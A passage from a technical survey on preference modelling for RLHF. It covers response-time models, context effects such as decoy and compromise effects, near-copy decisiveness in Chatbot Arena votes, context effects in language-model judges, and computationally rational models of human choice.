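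Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a version that starts at zero and has boundaries at +½ and −½. In this version, the probability of choosing the better option is $1/(1 + e^{-d})$, so the Bradley–Terry model appears once more, this time as the result of a process that unfolds over time. The model also predicts the average response time:

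$$\mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{\tanh(d/2)}{2d}$$

If $z$ is +1 when the person chooses the first option and −1 when they choose the second, the average of $z$ is $\tanh(d/2)$. Dividing one average by the other cancels the curved part and leaves the strength of the preference:

$$d = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

Response times are most useful when choices are nearly unanimous. The formulas give these values, with time in the model's own units:

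| Difference in utility | Choices of the better option | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.15 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.08 |

When the difference grows from 3 to 6, the share of choices rises by only five percentage points, which would take many comparisons to detect, but the response time falls by almost half.

In principle, response times can also help to separate β from the strength of preference. A cautious person sets the boundaries further apart and so chooses more consistently, just like someone with a high β. But caution slows decisions, whereas a strong preference speeds them up, so choices and response times together can distinguish the two if everyone's evidence is equally noisy. Sun and colleagues' formula does not do this, because it assumes the boundaries are the same distance apart for everyone. If someone sets them twice as far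 apart, the formula would make their preferences seem half as strong as they are.

Sun and colleagues wanted a model that could predict a new person's choices from a few examples, without retraining. They prove that a simplified transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, cannot always do this from choices alone, but can when response times are added. Under the same assumptions, however, ordinary logistic regression can recover a person's utilities from enough varied choices. The limit is therefore in the simplified network, and their broader claim that adaptation from choices is "fundamentally impossible" is too strong.

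They tested the idea with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Adding response times raised its accuracy from 69% to 88% on simulated choices by a type of person it had not seen in training. On types it had seen, accuracy fell slightly, from 92.5% to 90.5%. They also used an existing dataset in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods, knowing that they would receive one food from the chosen pair at random. After 16 example choices from people outside the training group, GPT-2 predicted further choices with 63% accuracy without response times and 71% with them. After four examples, accuracy was 58% without response times and 61% with them.

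These tests involved snacks and simulated people, not chatbot answers. An annotator who compares two long answers spends most of the time reading, and the formula has no term for reading time. The annotator may respond slowly because the answers are close in quality, because one of them is long, or because of a break. Sun and colleagues accept that response times may be hard to measure reliably in practice. Before developers could use them in RLHF, they would need at least to subtract reading time and allow for differences in caution between annotators.

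## How the other options on offer change a choice

The choice rules in the last section give each option a value that doesn't depend on the other options, but people often choose as if it does. A context effect is a change in the preference between options caused by the other options in the choice set. For example, a diner who usually prefers soup to salad may choose the salad when the menu also lists a smaller salad at the same price.

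In this section, "context" means the choice set. Researchers also use the word for the circumstances of asking, such as the wording of a question or the purpose of a purchase. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), the average language model chose a premium product more than twice as often after a cue about pleasure, such as buying a treat, as after a cue about usefulness. "Context" can also mean facts about the user that never reach the system, for example that the person asking a medical question is a nurse. The section on user models covers those facts.

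### The similarity, attraction and compromise effects

In the similarity effect, a new option takes its share mainly from the options that resemble it. Suppose commuters split evenly between driving and a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus on the same route. Luce's rule keeps the odds between car and red bus even, so it predicts a third for each option. In practice, the two buses would split the bus passengers and the drivers would keep driving. The same effect occurs in elections when two similar candidates split a vote, as Tomlinson and Benson note in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020).

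The attraction effect works in the opposite direction. An inferior option, called a decoy, makes the option it resembles more popular. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two sightseeing trips, one to Paris and one to London, both with free coffee. Suppose 70% of people choose Paris and 30% London. The travel agent then adds a second London trip that is identical to the first except that the coffee costs extra. If 40% of people now choose London with free coffee, the decoy has made that trip more popular, even though it gives nobody a new reason to visit London.

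In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular relative to the original alternative when a new option makes it the middle choice. Suppose shoppers divide evenly between a basic camera and a better, more expensive one. The shop then adds a professional model at twice the price. Now 25% of shoppers buy the professional model, 30% buy the basic camera, and 45% buy the better camera, which has become the middle option.

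All three effects violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because adding an option changes the odds of choosing one original option over the other. Some also violate regularity, the weaker requirement that adding an option should never raise another option's share.

| Effect | Shares before | Shares after | Odds between the original options | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Car 50%, red bus 50% | Car 50%, red bus 25%, blue bus 25% | From 1:1 to 2:1 | Holds |
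| Attraction | Paris 70%, London 30% | Better London trip 40%, the other two 60% together | From 7:3 to 3:2 or less | Broken |
| Compromise | Basic 50%, better 50% | Basic 30%, better 45%, professional 25% | From 1:1 to 2:3 | Holds here, but would break if the middle camera passed 50% |

Regularity separates effects that a better random utility model could explain from effects that no such model can. In these models, someone with a less favourable impression of London than of Paris will not choose London when a third trip is added, so London's share of choices can only fall or stay the same. This holds for any distribution of errors, provided that the new option doesn't change the impressions of the old ones.

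The similarity effect can occur without such a departure. If half of all commuters always prefer the car and half always prefer a bus, their combined choices produce the shares in the table even though every commuter obeys Luce's rule. Tomlinson and Benson make this point about the mixed logit, which assigns a separate set of fixed preferences to each group in a population. A violation of Luce's rule in pooled data may therefore be due only to differences between people.

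In experiments, people seldom choose the inferior decoy. In *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour*, participants choosing between gambles took the dominated decoy in 2% of attraction trials, but its presence affected which of the other gambles they chose. In compromise trials, where the extreme option was a reasonable choice, they took it 27% of the time, and it had a weaker effect on their choices between the remaining options.

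### Why the other options matter

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the similarity problem in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using two recordings of the same piece of music. People choosing between two near-copies compare them on the few details that differ, so a slightly better recording may beat the other most of the time. When the alternative to either recording is a different piece of music, the choice depends on the listener's taste, and the small difference in quality between the recordings matters much less.

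In 1972, Amos Tversky proposed elimination by aspects, a mental procedure that would produce the similarity effect. A person picks a desirable feature at random, with important features more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it. The person repeats this until one option remains. A commuter who starts with "no waiting at a stop" discards both buses, while one who starts with "cheap" discards the car and then chooses between the buses by colour. Adding a blue bus therefore leaves the car's share unchanged and halves the red bus's share. However, the procedure always satisfies regularity, so it cannot explain the attraction effect.

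In decision field theory, which Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend introduced in 1993, preferences build up over time, as they do in the drift-diffusion model. The person's attention moves between attributes, and each option gains or loses appeal relative to the others depending on how well it does on the attribute being considered. Both buses gain appeal while a commuter thinks about cost and lose it while the commuter thinks about comfort, so the random fluctuations in their appeal are correlated. When the commuter compares the two buses, the shared fluctuations cancel and even a small difference shows clearly. A 2001 extension of the theory adds competition between options, which is stronger when they are similar, and this allows it to produce the attraction and compromise effects as well.

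Attraction also has a simpler explanation in terms of rank. *Attraction to similar options* describes a cinema that sells a small popcorn for $3 and a large one for $6.50, then adds a medium one for $7. Suppose customers give each option one point for every other option that is smaller and one for every other option that is more expensive. At first the small and large popcorn have one point each. The medium popcorn is smaller and more expensive than the large one, so adding it gives the large one two more points. The small one gains only one point, for being cheaper, so the large one now leads 3 to 2.

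Counting ranks does not produce the compromise effect, though. The middle option beats one rival on each of the two attributes, while each extreme option beats both rivals on one attribute and neither on the other, so all three score two. Giving the attributes unequal weights helps one of the extremes and never the middle. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) proves a similar result for its own rank-based choice rule. The attraction and compromise effects may therefore need different explanations, or at least a more complicated shared one.

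Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, suggest that people compare two options only on the features that stand out. If $x_{ip}$ is the value of feature $p$ for option $i$, and $w_p$ is the weight that people give it, the log-odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ are

$$\sum_{p \in T(i,j)} w_p \,(x_{ip} - x_{jp})$$

where $T(i,j)$ contains the few features on which the two options differ most. If it contains every feature, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Otherwise a person may use different features for different pairs, and their choices can even go in a circle.

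The main evidence comes from an earlier study in which people judged which of two American voting districts had the more compact shape. Everyone chose district A over B, and 67% chose B over C. Since B tends to beat C, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A will beat C even more easily than it beats B, but only 70% chose A over C. Bower and Balzano point out that A differs from both others in how indented its outline looks, while B and C look similarly indented, so people comparing them have to weigh everything else. This explains why B and C are hard to compare, but it is less clear why A does so much worse against C than against B.

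Their model learned from 5,150 such comparisons and then predicted how people would rank larger groups of districts. It did better than the Bradley–Terry model on six of seven test sets, but the two were roughly equal on a second dataset, about shoes. De Peuter and colleagues later fitted both models to four datasets of human choices, including the districts. Accounting for attention to salient features did not improve predictions of new choices, though on the districts the inferred utilities agreed somewhat better with rankings that people had made separately. They described each district with six features, whereas Bower and Balzano had used 27, so there were fewer features for people to ignore. The idea is plausible, but its advantage varies between datasets and may depend on how researchers describe the options.

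More recent theories treat context effects as sensible inferences by people who perceive the options imperfectly, and the next section takes these up.

### How robust the attraction effect is

Researchers disagree about whether the attraction effect matters much outside stylised experiments, where each option is often just a pair of numbers. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* lists studies that found it in gambles, consumer products, visual judgements, movement planning, animals and slime mould. But in 2014, two groups (Frederick, Lee and Baskin; Yang and Lynn) cast doubt on it in consumer choice.

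Joel Huber, who first reported the effect with two colleagues in 1982, answered the critics that year. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, summarise the dispute and side with him, saying that the effect appears consistently when experimenters keep the main features of the original design. They offer a reasonable defence of the effect's existence, but they also concede much of what the critics care about, since a shopper comparing jackets doesn't see them as two columns of numbers. They add that a badly placed decoy can have no effect or the opposite effect. Placing a superior option near the target can also make people less likely to choose the target, a pattern that *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* calls the repulsion effect.

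Two studies from 2025 help explain the mixed results. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* found a robust effect when people judged star shapes, where one item was clearly inferior to another overall. Shapes without that relation did not reliably produce the effect, which may account for earlier failures with visual tasks. In *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, the effect was proportional to how well the manipulated feature predicted the outcome people wanted, so people seem to use a decoy more when it is informative.

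This suggests that attraction between chatbot answers would be most likely when one is plainly a worse version of another, such as the same explanation with a step missing. Annotators would have no such clear comparison between two answers that take different approaches.

### Learning context effects from data

Tomlinson and Benson avoid choosing between these explanations. Their linear context logit learns how the choice set changes the importance of each feature:

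$$P_S(i) = \frac{\exp\left([\theta + A\,\bar{x}_S] \cdot x_i\right)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp\left([\theta + A\,\bar{x}_S] \cdot x_j\right)}$$

Here $x_i$ lists the features of option $i$, $\bar{x}_S$ is their average over the choice set $S$, and $\theta$ holds the person's usual weights. The matrix $A$ holds the context effects, where $A_{pq}$ is how much the weight on feature $p$ rises when the average of feature $q$ rises by one unit. If all the entries are zero, context has no effect and the formula satisfies Luce's rule.

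Tomlinson and Benson's example uses restaurants with three features: price, speed of service and wine selection, each measured from an average of zero. Burger Express has the values (−1, 2, −1), Steak Deluxe (1, 0, 1) and Château Caviar (1, −3, 2). A diner's usual weights are −1 for price, 1 for speed and 1 for wine. Each extra unit of average price adds 1 to the weight on wine and subtracts 1 from the weight on speed, because a diner choosing among expensive places cares more about wine and less about waiting. The formula then gives these results for pairs of restaurants:

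| Pair | Average price | Weights on price, speed and wine | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger Express and Steak Deluxe | 0 | −1, 1, 1 | 88% choose Burger Express |
| Steak Deluxe and Château Caviar | 1 | −1, 0, 2 | 88% choose Château Caviar |
| Burger Express and Château Caviar | 0 | −1, 1, 1 | 98% choose Burger Express |

With the usual weights, 88% of diners would choose Steak Deluxe over Château Caviar. The context reverses that preference.

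When Tomlinson and Benson fitted the model to existing datasets, they found that people chose more expensive hotels when the hotels on offer had high star ratings. People who saw more oily kinds of sushi were more averse to oiliness. The researchers acknowledge that these findings are correlations. A traveller with a large budget may search for luxurious hotels and also pay more, in which case the list reflects the traveller's taste rather than changing it.

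The diagonal entries of $A$ describe how each feature affects its own weight. A negative entry is consistent with the classical similarity effect and a positive one with the classical attraction effect. The model is practical to fit because the usual training loss has no misleading local minima, but the data must be varied. With $d$ features, the model has $d^2 + d$ parameters, and fitting it requires at least $d + 1$ choice sets whose averages differ in independent ways. Twenty features would mean 420 parameters.

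De Peuter and colleagues compared the linear context logit with the Bradley–Terry model on hotels, voting districts, cars and rental properties. The linear context logit's loss on held-out choices was 1.7% to 3.7% lower. They also measured how well the utilities inferred from pairs of districts matched other people's rankings. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the linear context logit scored 0.29 and Bradley–Terry 0.16. Modelling context improved both results, but a model that predicts choices slightly better can still recover people's preferences poorly.

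### When annotators see only two answers

The standard RLHF interface shows two answers, so no third option can act as a decoy, but each answer is still judged in the context of the other. In the restaurant example, diners choose Burger Express over Steak Deluxe at log-odds of 2, and Steak Deluxe over Château Caviar at log-odds of −2. Under the product rule, these add to zero, which implies an even split between Burger Express and Château Caviar. The model instead predicts a 98% chance of choosing Burger Express. A reward model with one score per restaurant could not fit all three results.

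Not every context effect leaves such a trace. If $A$ has only diagonal entries, the log-odds for two options reduce to a difference between two fixed scores, in which each feature contributes

$$\theta_p x_p + \tfrac{1}{2} A_{pp} x_p^2$$

A flexible reward model can learn this curve as if it were an ordinary preference. We then cannot tell from comparisons of two answers whether annotators' preferences actually follow the curve or their weights shift from pair to pair. Telling these apart requires showing annotators three or more answers together. Some datasets do this, including PRISM, in which people rated up to four answers at once.

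For most preference data, the testable question is whether the product rule fails systematically. Debreu's example predicts that people should choose between near-copies more consistently than the options' scores imply.

### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction on votes from Chatbot Arena, Arena's public comparison site, which ranks models by Bradley–Terry scores. Its data suit the test because developers release many near-copies, such as dated versions of one model or a large and a small model from the same generation.

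The main dataset has 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Bakshi and colleagues add one multiplier to the usual formula:

$$\log \frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = k_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of model $i$, and $k_{ij}$ is the decisiveness of the pair, which acts like a rationality parameter β that depends on how the two models are related. It is fixed at 1 for unrelated models and was estimated for three kinds of related models. The highest estimate, 1.37, raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%.

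| Related models | Decisiveness (95% interval) | With ties included | Votes from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Different generations from one lab | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.13 | 1.17 |

For example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, beat the 8-billion-parameter version in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes. Based on how each did against the same other models, the larger version should have won 60.3%.

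The estimates depend on how ties are treated. Voters called a tie in 44% of comparisons between versions and 35% of comparisons between unrelated models, and the main analysis drops those votes. Including them lowers the figure for versions considerably but hardly changes the other two. The newer dataset gives results in the same direction, but it has only a thirteenth as many votes, too few to establish each figure separately. Bakshi and colleagues also checked whether release timing could explain the result. It probably does not, because unrelated models released within two weeks of each other had a decisiveness of 0.99.

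Correlated noise would explain the pattern. If two impressions have errors with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, the difference between them has variance $2\sigma^2(1 - \rho)$. A higher correlation leaves less noise in the comparison, so the better model wins more often. Relative to unrelated pairs with correlation $\rho_0$, decisiveness is

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho_0}{1 - \rho}}$$

If errors for unrelated models are uncorrelated, the three estimates correspond to correlations of 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20. These values are approximate because the formula comes from Thurstone's model with normal errors. They would be higher if unrelated models also shared some of their error, which seems likely because developers train them in similar ways.

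Differences between voters could produce the same pattern. Suppose some voters like chatty answers, others hate them, and two sibling models are equally chatty. When either sibling faces a terse rival, the disagreement over chattiness pulls the result towards an even split. This disagreement has no effect when the siblings face each other. Bakshi and colleagues accept that their data cannot separate this explanation from a similarity effect within each vote. They present evidence against limited attention, which would make similar answers harder to tell apart and votes between them less decisive.

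Similarity of wording also predicted decisiveness. Knowing which models were related added little to this prediction in the 2025 data, but still helped in the 2024 data. In both datasets, similarity of wording and formatting mattered more than similarity of meaning.

Correcting for family relations hardly changes the order of models on the leaderboard, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated ones. The scores are less reliable for a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one, because on votes held out from fitting, they put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to even. A correction learned on earlier data did not clearly improve predictions of which model would win in later data. A simpler remedy may be to collect direct votes between the two versions. Simulations by Bakshi and colleagues suggest that about 260 votes are enough to estimate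 the win rate to within three percentage points.

#### A test with three answers

Arena votes can test the product rule but not the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because testing the latter requires a larger choice set. Bakshi and colleagues therefore had four language models judge sets of two or three answers to 200 prompts, making 138,400 judgements in all. Each test set contained two answers from sibling models and one from a model outside their family. In the control set, an unrelated answer of similar strength replaced one of the siblings' answers.

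If near-copies split each other's votes, the outsider should do better against the remaining sibling in the test set than in the control set. Its log-odds against that sibling were higher in the test set by 0.10 on average (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), well below the 0.69 expected for a perfect copy under elimination by aspects. When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the difference shrank to 0.03 and the interval included zero, though two of the four judges still showed a clear effect.

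The drop suggests that much of the pooled effect comes from siblings doing well and badly on the same prompts. This is the commuter problem again, with prompts in place of people. There is less evidence from human choices. In PRISM, people's ratings of related answers on the same screen rose and fell together more than their ratings of unrelated ones, as we would expect if the noise were correlated. But the only clear shift in their choices involved one pair, Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

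#### Why this does not settle the question for reward models

Bakshi and colleagues caution that the Arena result may not carry over to RLHF. An Arena score summarises a model over many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt, so the result may disappear in a reward model if it comes from averaging over prompts. But they also hypothesise that annotators might tell apart two answers sampled from the same model more decisively than answers from different models, because such pairs are about as close to copies as preference data gets. A reward model with a single β would then exaggerate the differences between answers from the same model.

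Bakshi and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 177,467 human comparisons of summaries from 2020. Pairs from the same model had a decisiveness of 1.17 in the full dataset, but only 1.02 in the portion the original developers set aside for training. Votes were also less decisive when the summaries were more similar, the opposite of the Arena pattern. They call the test inconclusive, which the mixed results justify. De Peuter and colleagues have also not applied their models to language-model training. They note that a suitable model would also have to describe how annotators read and interpret the answers.

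### Language models as choosers

Context effects also matter when a language model replaces the annotator. Valkanova and Yordanov asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose whom to hire for six jobs. In one test, a nursing candidate had three years' experience of clinical decisions and six of patient care, while another had six years of clinical decisions and three of patient care. The researchers then added a candidate with two years of clinical decisions and five of patient care, less of both than the first candidate.

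With the decoy present, both models more often chose the candidate who dominated it. The one exception was GPT-4's choice of a mechanical engineer, where the effect appeared only when the researchers gave the decoy different qualifications. They averaged over every order of the candidates, because language models often favour a particular position or letter. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect. GPT-4 also showed signs of the compromise effect. These are old models, and the candidates were the kind of stylised numerical options on which people show the attraction effect most reliably.

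Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) ran a larger and more recent test on a different kind of choice in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* They studied Jev, a commercial service that returns a probability for each option on a list. They registered their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls, mostly asking Jev to sort customer messages into categories. For each message, they tracked the odds between the correct category and its strongest rival as they added other options.

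Every added category changed the odds. Even an unrelated news topic that received almost no probability typically changed them by a factor of about 1.2, after the researchers allowed for random variation between identical calls to Jev. Adding a category similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer, which is the similarity effect. The researchers conclude that Jev shows no attraction effect, but their decoys were similar to an existing category, not clearly inferior to it. The result therefore does not conflict with the hiring experiment.

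They also added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, which allows a direct comparison between Luce's rule and elimination by aspects:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Paraphrase of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the addition | 66% | 34% | – |
| Luce's rule predicts | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| Elimination by aspects predicts | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Jev's probabilities | 64% | 24% | 12% |

Jev kept the correct answer's share almost intact, as elimination by aspects predicts, but gave the paraphrase less than an equal share of the rest. The distortion grew as the list got longer. With 255 options, many of them irrelevant, the odds typically changed by a factor of nearly three.

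An AI judge that reads several answers in one prompt can be influenced in the same kind of way. A reward model scores each answer separately, with no information about the others, so decoys can't affect its scores. For the same reason, it can't represent a context effect in the annotators who supplied its training data. Rajput and colleagues tested separate scoring with Jev by asking it a yes-or-no question about each option. The other options then had almost no influence, but Jev picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

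## People who choose as well as their limits allow

Computational rationality is the theory that people act as well as they can given their limits of perception, memory and computation. Under this theory, even choices that seem inconsistent may be the best a person can make. For example, someone might switch from Paris to London because a worse version of the London trip has been added to the options. If they can't judge the trips precisely, switching may be their best choice even though their wishes never change. To apply the theory, a researcher specifies what the person wants, what situations they expect to meet and what their mind can do, then works out the best behaviour within those limits.

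A perfectly rational customer comparing two phone contracts, each with a dozen fees, would add up all the fees and choose the cheaper contract. A Boltzmann-rational customer would usually choose the cheaper one, with a chance of error that depends only on β and the difference in total cost. A list of biases might include people's tendency to underestimate prices ending in 99. A computationally rational customer with time to add only four fees would check the four that usually matter most. This customer would make predictable mistakes, mostly when much of a contract's cost is in the unchecked fees, and would make fewer with more time.

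In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend this approach, which they call resource rationality, for AI systems that infer what people want. They argue that a list of biases includes only those psychologists have discovered, and that a missing bias will distort the inferred preferences. Researchers can instead use limits on time and memory to form hypotheses about where people will go wrong. For example, people may overestimate the risk of extreme events because they judge from a few remembered cases, and they may fall back on habits because planning takes time and effort.

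Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that modelling such limits may also help solve a problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's goals from their mistakes. This seems partly right. If we assume that people pursue their goals as well as they can, a chess player who defends well for thirty moves and then overlooks a trap probably wanted to win. But a player who wanted to make exactly those moves would also have acted perfectly, whatever his limits. To rule out that explanation, we also need to restrict what people can plausibly want.

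### Using RL to simulate a person

The best behaviour under a set of limits is often hard to calculate, but researchers can use RL to find it. They train a simulated person rather than a language model. The reward represents the person's goal, and the environment includes the person's mental limits.

*Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues, 2016) studies a model of this kind from human–computer interaction. It simulates someone searching a computer menu of eight items, arranged in two groups of four with related meanings. The simulated user has to select a target item or report that it is missing. At each step it can do one of these or look at an item, which takes time and reveals how close that item's meaning is to the target's. It receives a large reward for a correct ending and a large penalty for a wrong one.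 Over 20 million practice rounds, RL finds a search strategy that nobody programmed, and the strategy depends on limits such as how long each look takes.

The researchers then estimated those limits from real users' click times. No formula gives the probability of a click time for a particular set of limits, so they used approximate Bayesian computation. They chose plausible values, trained a simulated user with them, compared its click times with those of 21 participants, and favoured values that produced similar times. Because each simulation took hours, they used a statistical model to choose which values to try next.

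The model's original designers had taken the duration of a look, 400 milliseconds, from earlier research. With that value, the simulated users took 1.49 seconds on average, while real users took 0.92. Kangasrääsiö and colleagues inferred a duration of 244 milliseconds, which gave an average of 0.93 seconds. That match is a weak test because they had fitted the model to the real users' times, but the inferred duration is plausible and close to what researchers often find in reading.

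The average also obscured an error when the target was missing: real users gave up after 0.49 seconds, while simulated users took about three times as long. The researchers therefore added a selection delay and a chance that users remembered the menu, which reduced the predicted time to 0.57 seconds. They also fitted a later version to five individual users and estimated their chances of remembering a menu at 54% to 76%. These models usually predicted each user's behaviour better than a single model for everyone, though the comparison relied partly on the click times used for fitting.

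Repeated RL runs sometimes produced different search strategies under the same limits. Several strategies may be almost equally good, in which case the theory doesn't predict which one a person will use.

The researchers knew the users' goal in this task, so they only had to infer the users' limits. Preference learning has to infer the goal as well.

### How stable utilities can produce context effects

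*Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied computational rationality to the attraction, compromise and similarity effects. Its simulated person has a fixed utility $u_i$ for each option but can observe that utility only indirectly.

The person starts by estimating the value of each option. A gamble that pays $v$ dollars with probability $p$ is worth $pv$ on average, but mental arithmetic is unreliable, so the estimate is

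$$\tilde{u}_i = u_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

The person also compares the options on one attribute at a time, noting which gamble is more likely to pay and which pays more. The result of each comparison is "less", "about equal" or "more", but with a small probability the person answers at random instead of comparing correctly. These comparisons are simpler than multiplication and go wrong for partly different reasons, so they add information.

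Finally, the person combines both kinds of evidence using Bayes' rule. If $\tilde{o}$ contains all the comparisons, the person chooses the option with the highest

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_i \mid \tilde{u}, \tilde{o}\right]$$

This is the average utility of option $i$ across all the choice sets that could have produced the same estimates and comparisons.

A decoy matters because beating another option is evidence of quality. Suppose we know nothing about A and B, so each is equally likely to be better. If we then learn that B beats a third option, D, only three of the six possible rankings remain: B > A > D, B > D > A and A > B > D. B beats A in two of them, so the probability that B is better than A rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

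The same reasoning works for separate attributes. Suppose a person expects probabilities to be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and payoffs independently between $0 and $20. Gamble A is more likely to pay, while gamble B pays more. If the person knew only how the gambles ranked on each attribute, their average values would be:

| Third gamble, D | Average value of A | Average value of B | Average value of D |
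|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.44 | $4.44 | – |
| Worse than A on both attributes, likelier to pay than B | $7.50 | $3.75 | $2.50 |
| Worse than B on both attributes, pays more than A | $3.75 | $7.50 | $2.50 |
| Pays more than B but is less likely to pay | $3.75 | $5.00 | $3.75 |

The second and third rows produce the attraction effect. The last row produces the compromise effect. There, B becomes the middle option and gains from being moderate on both attributes, because a gamble's value is its probability multiplied by its payoff. The compromise effect depends on what the person expects. If all payoffs lay between $90 and $110, the gamble most likely to pay would have the highest average value. If the two attributes were added on equal scales instead of multiplied, the averages in the last row would tie.

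If the person's direct estimates were exact, the comparisons would add nothing and the attraction effect would disappear. The noisier the estimates are, the more the comparisons matter. In simulations by Howes and colleagues, simulated people who used both estimates and comparisons won more than those who relied on noisy estimates alone. This advantage depends on the options coming from the range the person expects. A travel agent who adds a poor London trip on purpose exploits the inference, because that trip is not evidence of the better London trip's quality.

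Unlike a standard random utility model, this model can violate regularity, because adding a third option changes the person's impression of the first two. Its explanation of the similarity effect is simpler. When two options are nearly identical, the people who would have chosen one of them split between the two.

### Testing the explanation

Howes and colleagues compared the model with an experiment by Douglas Wedell. People chose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, each worth about $10 on average. The decoy was a 78% chance of $10 in one version and a 62% chance of $13 in the other. In about 20% of such pairs, people both times chose whichever gamble dominated the decoy. A control decoy that favoured neither gamble had no such effect. With three fitted parameters, the model reproduced the results for all four decoy positions with an average error of 1.2 percentage points.

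A stricter test fitted the parameters only to choices that went against the decoy. The model then correctly predicted which three decoy positions would produce the attraction effect and which one would not, but it predicted larger effects than people showed. Because even noisy estimates can reveal a large difference in value, the theory also fits the finding in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* that the effect disappeared when one gamble was worth far more than the other.

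Options that people can see but not choose are harder for the theory to explain. Howes and colleagues predict that an unavailable superior option makes people less likely to choose the inferior option beside it. An experiment with lotteries found this effect, but two experiments with consumer products mostly did not. In the first, the inferior option became more popular for four of the five positions tested. In the second, 79 of 262 people reliably favoured it more, 27 favoured it less, and the rest showed a mixed effect or none. Howes and colleagues note that the 27 chose as the theory predicts and call their choices rational. The claim that such behaviour can be rational still stands, but the theory does not predict what most of the participants did.

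*Learning What to Want* argues instead that value itself depends on context, as in accounts of constructed preferences. If other options merely reveal a stable preference, it argues, people should eventually learn that preference and stop reversing their choices. The repeated reversals observed in experiments and markets would then count against stable preferences. This objection is weaker against Howes and colleagues, because their simulated person makes new noisy observations for each choice and so can keep reversing. However, their model doesn't explain why someone would learn nothing from seeing the same options again.

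### From predicting choices to inferring preferences

Howes and colleagues predicted choices from known utilities. De Peuter and colleagues reversed the problem, which made the calculation much harder. An observer sees the options $x$ and the choice $y$, but not the noisy impressions that led to it. The probability of the choice, given the person's utility weights $w$ and limits $\theta$, is therefore an average over every impression the person might have had:

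$$P(y \mid x, w, \theta) = \iint \mathbf{1}\left[y = \arg\max_i \mathbb{E}[u_i \mid \tilde{u}, \tilde{o}, w, \theta]\right] p(\tilde{u} \mid x, w, \theta)\, p(\tilde{o} \mid x, \theta)\, d\tilde{u}\, d\tilde{o}$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when those impressions would lead to the recorded choice and 0 otherwise. The expectation inside it requires another average, over every set of options that could have produced the impressions. In general, neither average has a simple formula. Howes and colleagues approximated the inner one with a table of about 1.26 billion possible impressions, which they filled in using between one and fifty billion simulated observations. Preference learning has to consider many possible utility functions, and each would need its own table.

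De Peuter and colleagues replaced the two averages with neural networks. To train the first, $\hat{u}$, they drew random weights, limits and option sets, calculated the true utilities and generated noisy impressions. The network learned to recover the utilities from those impressions by minimising

$$L_{\text{util}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\| \hat{u}(\tilde{u}, \tilde{o}, w, \theta) - u \right\|^2\right]$$

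The guess with the lowest average squared error is the conditional mean, so a perfectly trained network would return the Bayesian estimate without calculating the integral.

The second network, $\hat{q}$, predicts choices from the options, weights and limits, without access to the impressions. The researchers trained it on simulated people who always chose the option that the first network rated highest, $y^* = \arg\max_i \hat{u}_i$. Its loss was

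$$L_{\text{pol}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \hat{q}(y^* \mid x, w, \theta)\right]$$

This second network is the computationally rational choice surrogate, or CRCS. Once the researchers had trained it, they could hold it fixed and adjust $w$ and $\theta$ to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. On sets of three gambles, the first network ranked the options in the same order as the original method of Howes and colleagues about 92% of the time.

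CRCS can't represent one attribute changing the importance of another, as when high average prices make diners care more about wine. The linear context logit represents this by adjusting the utility weights, so De Peuter and colleagues built a combined model, LC-CRCS, which makes the same adjustment before passing the weights to CRCS.

### Fit to human choices

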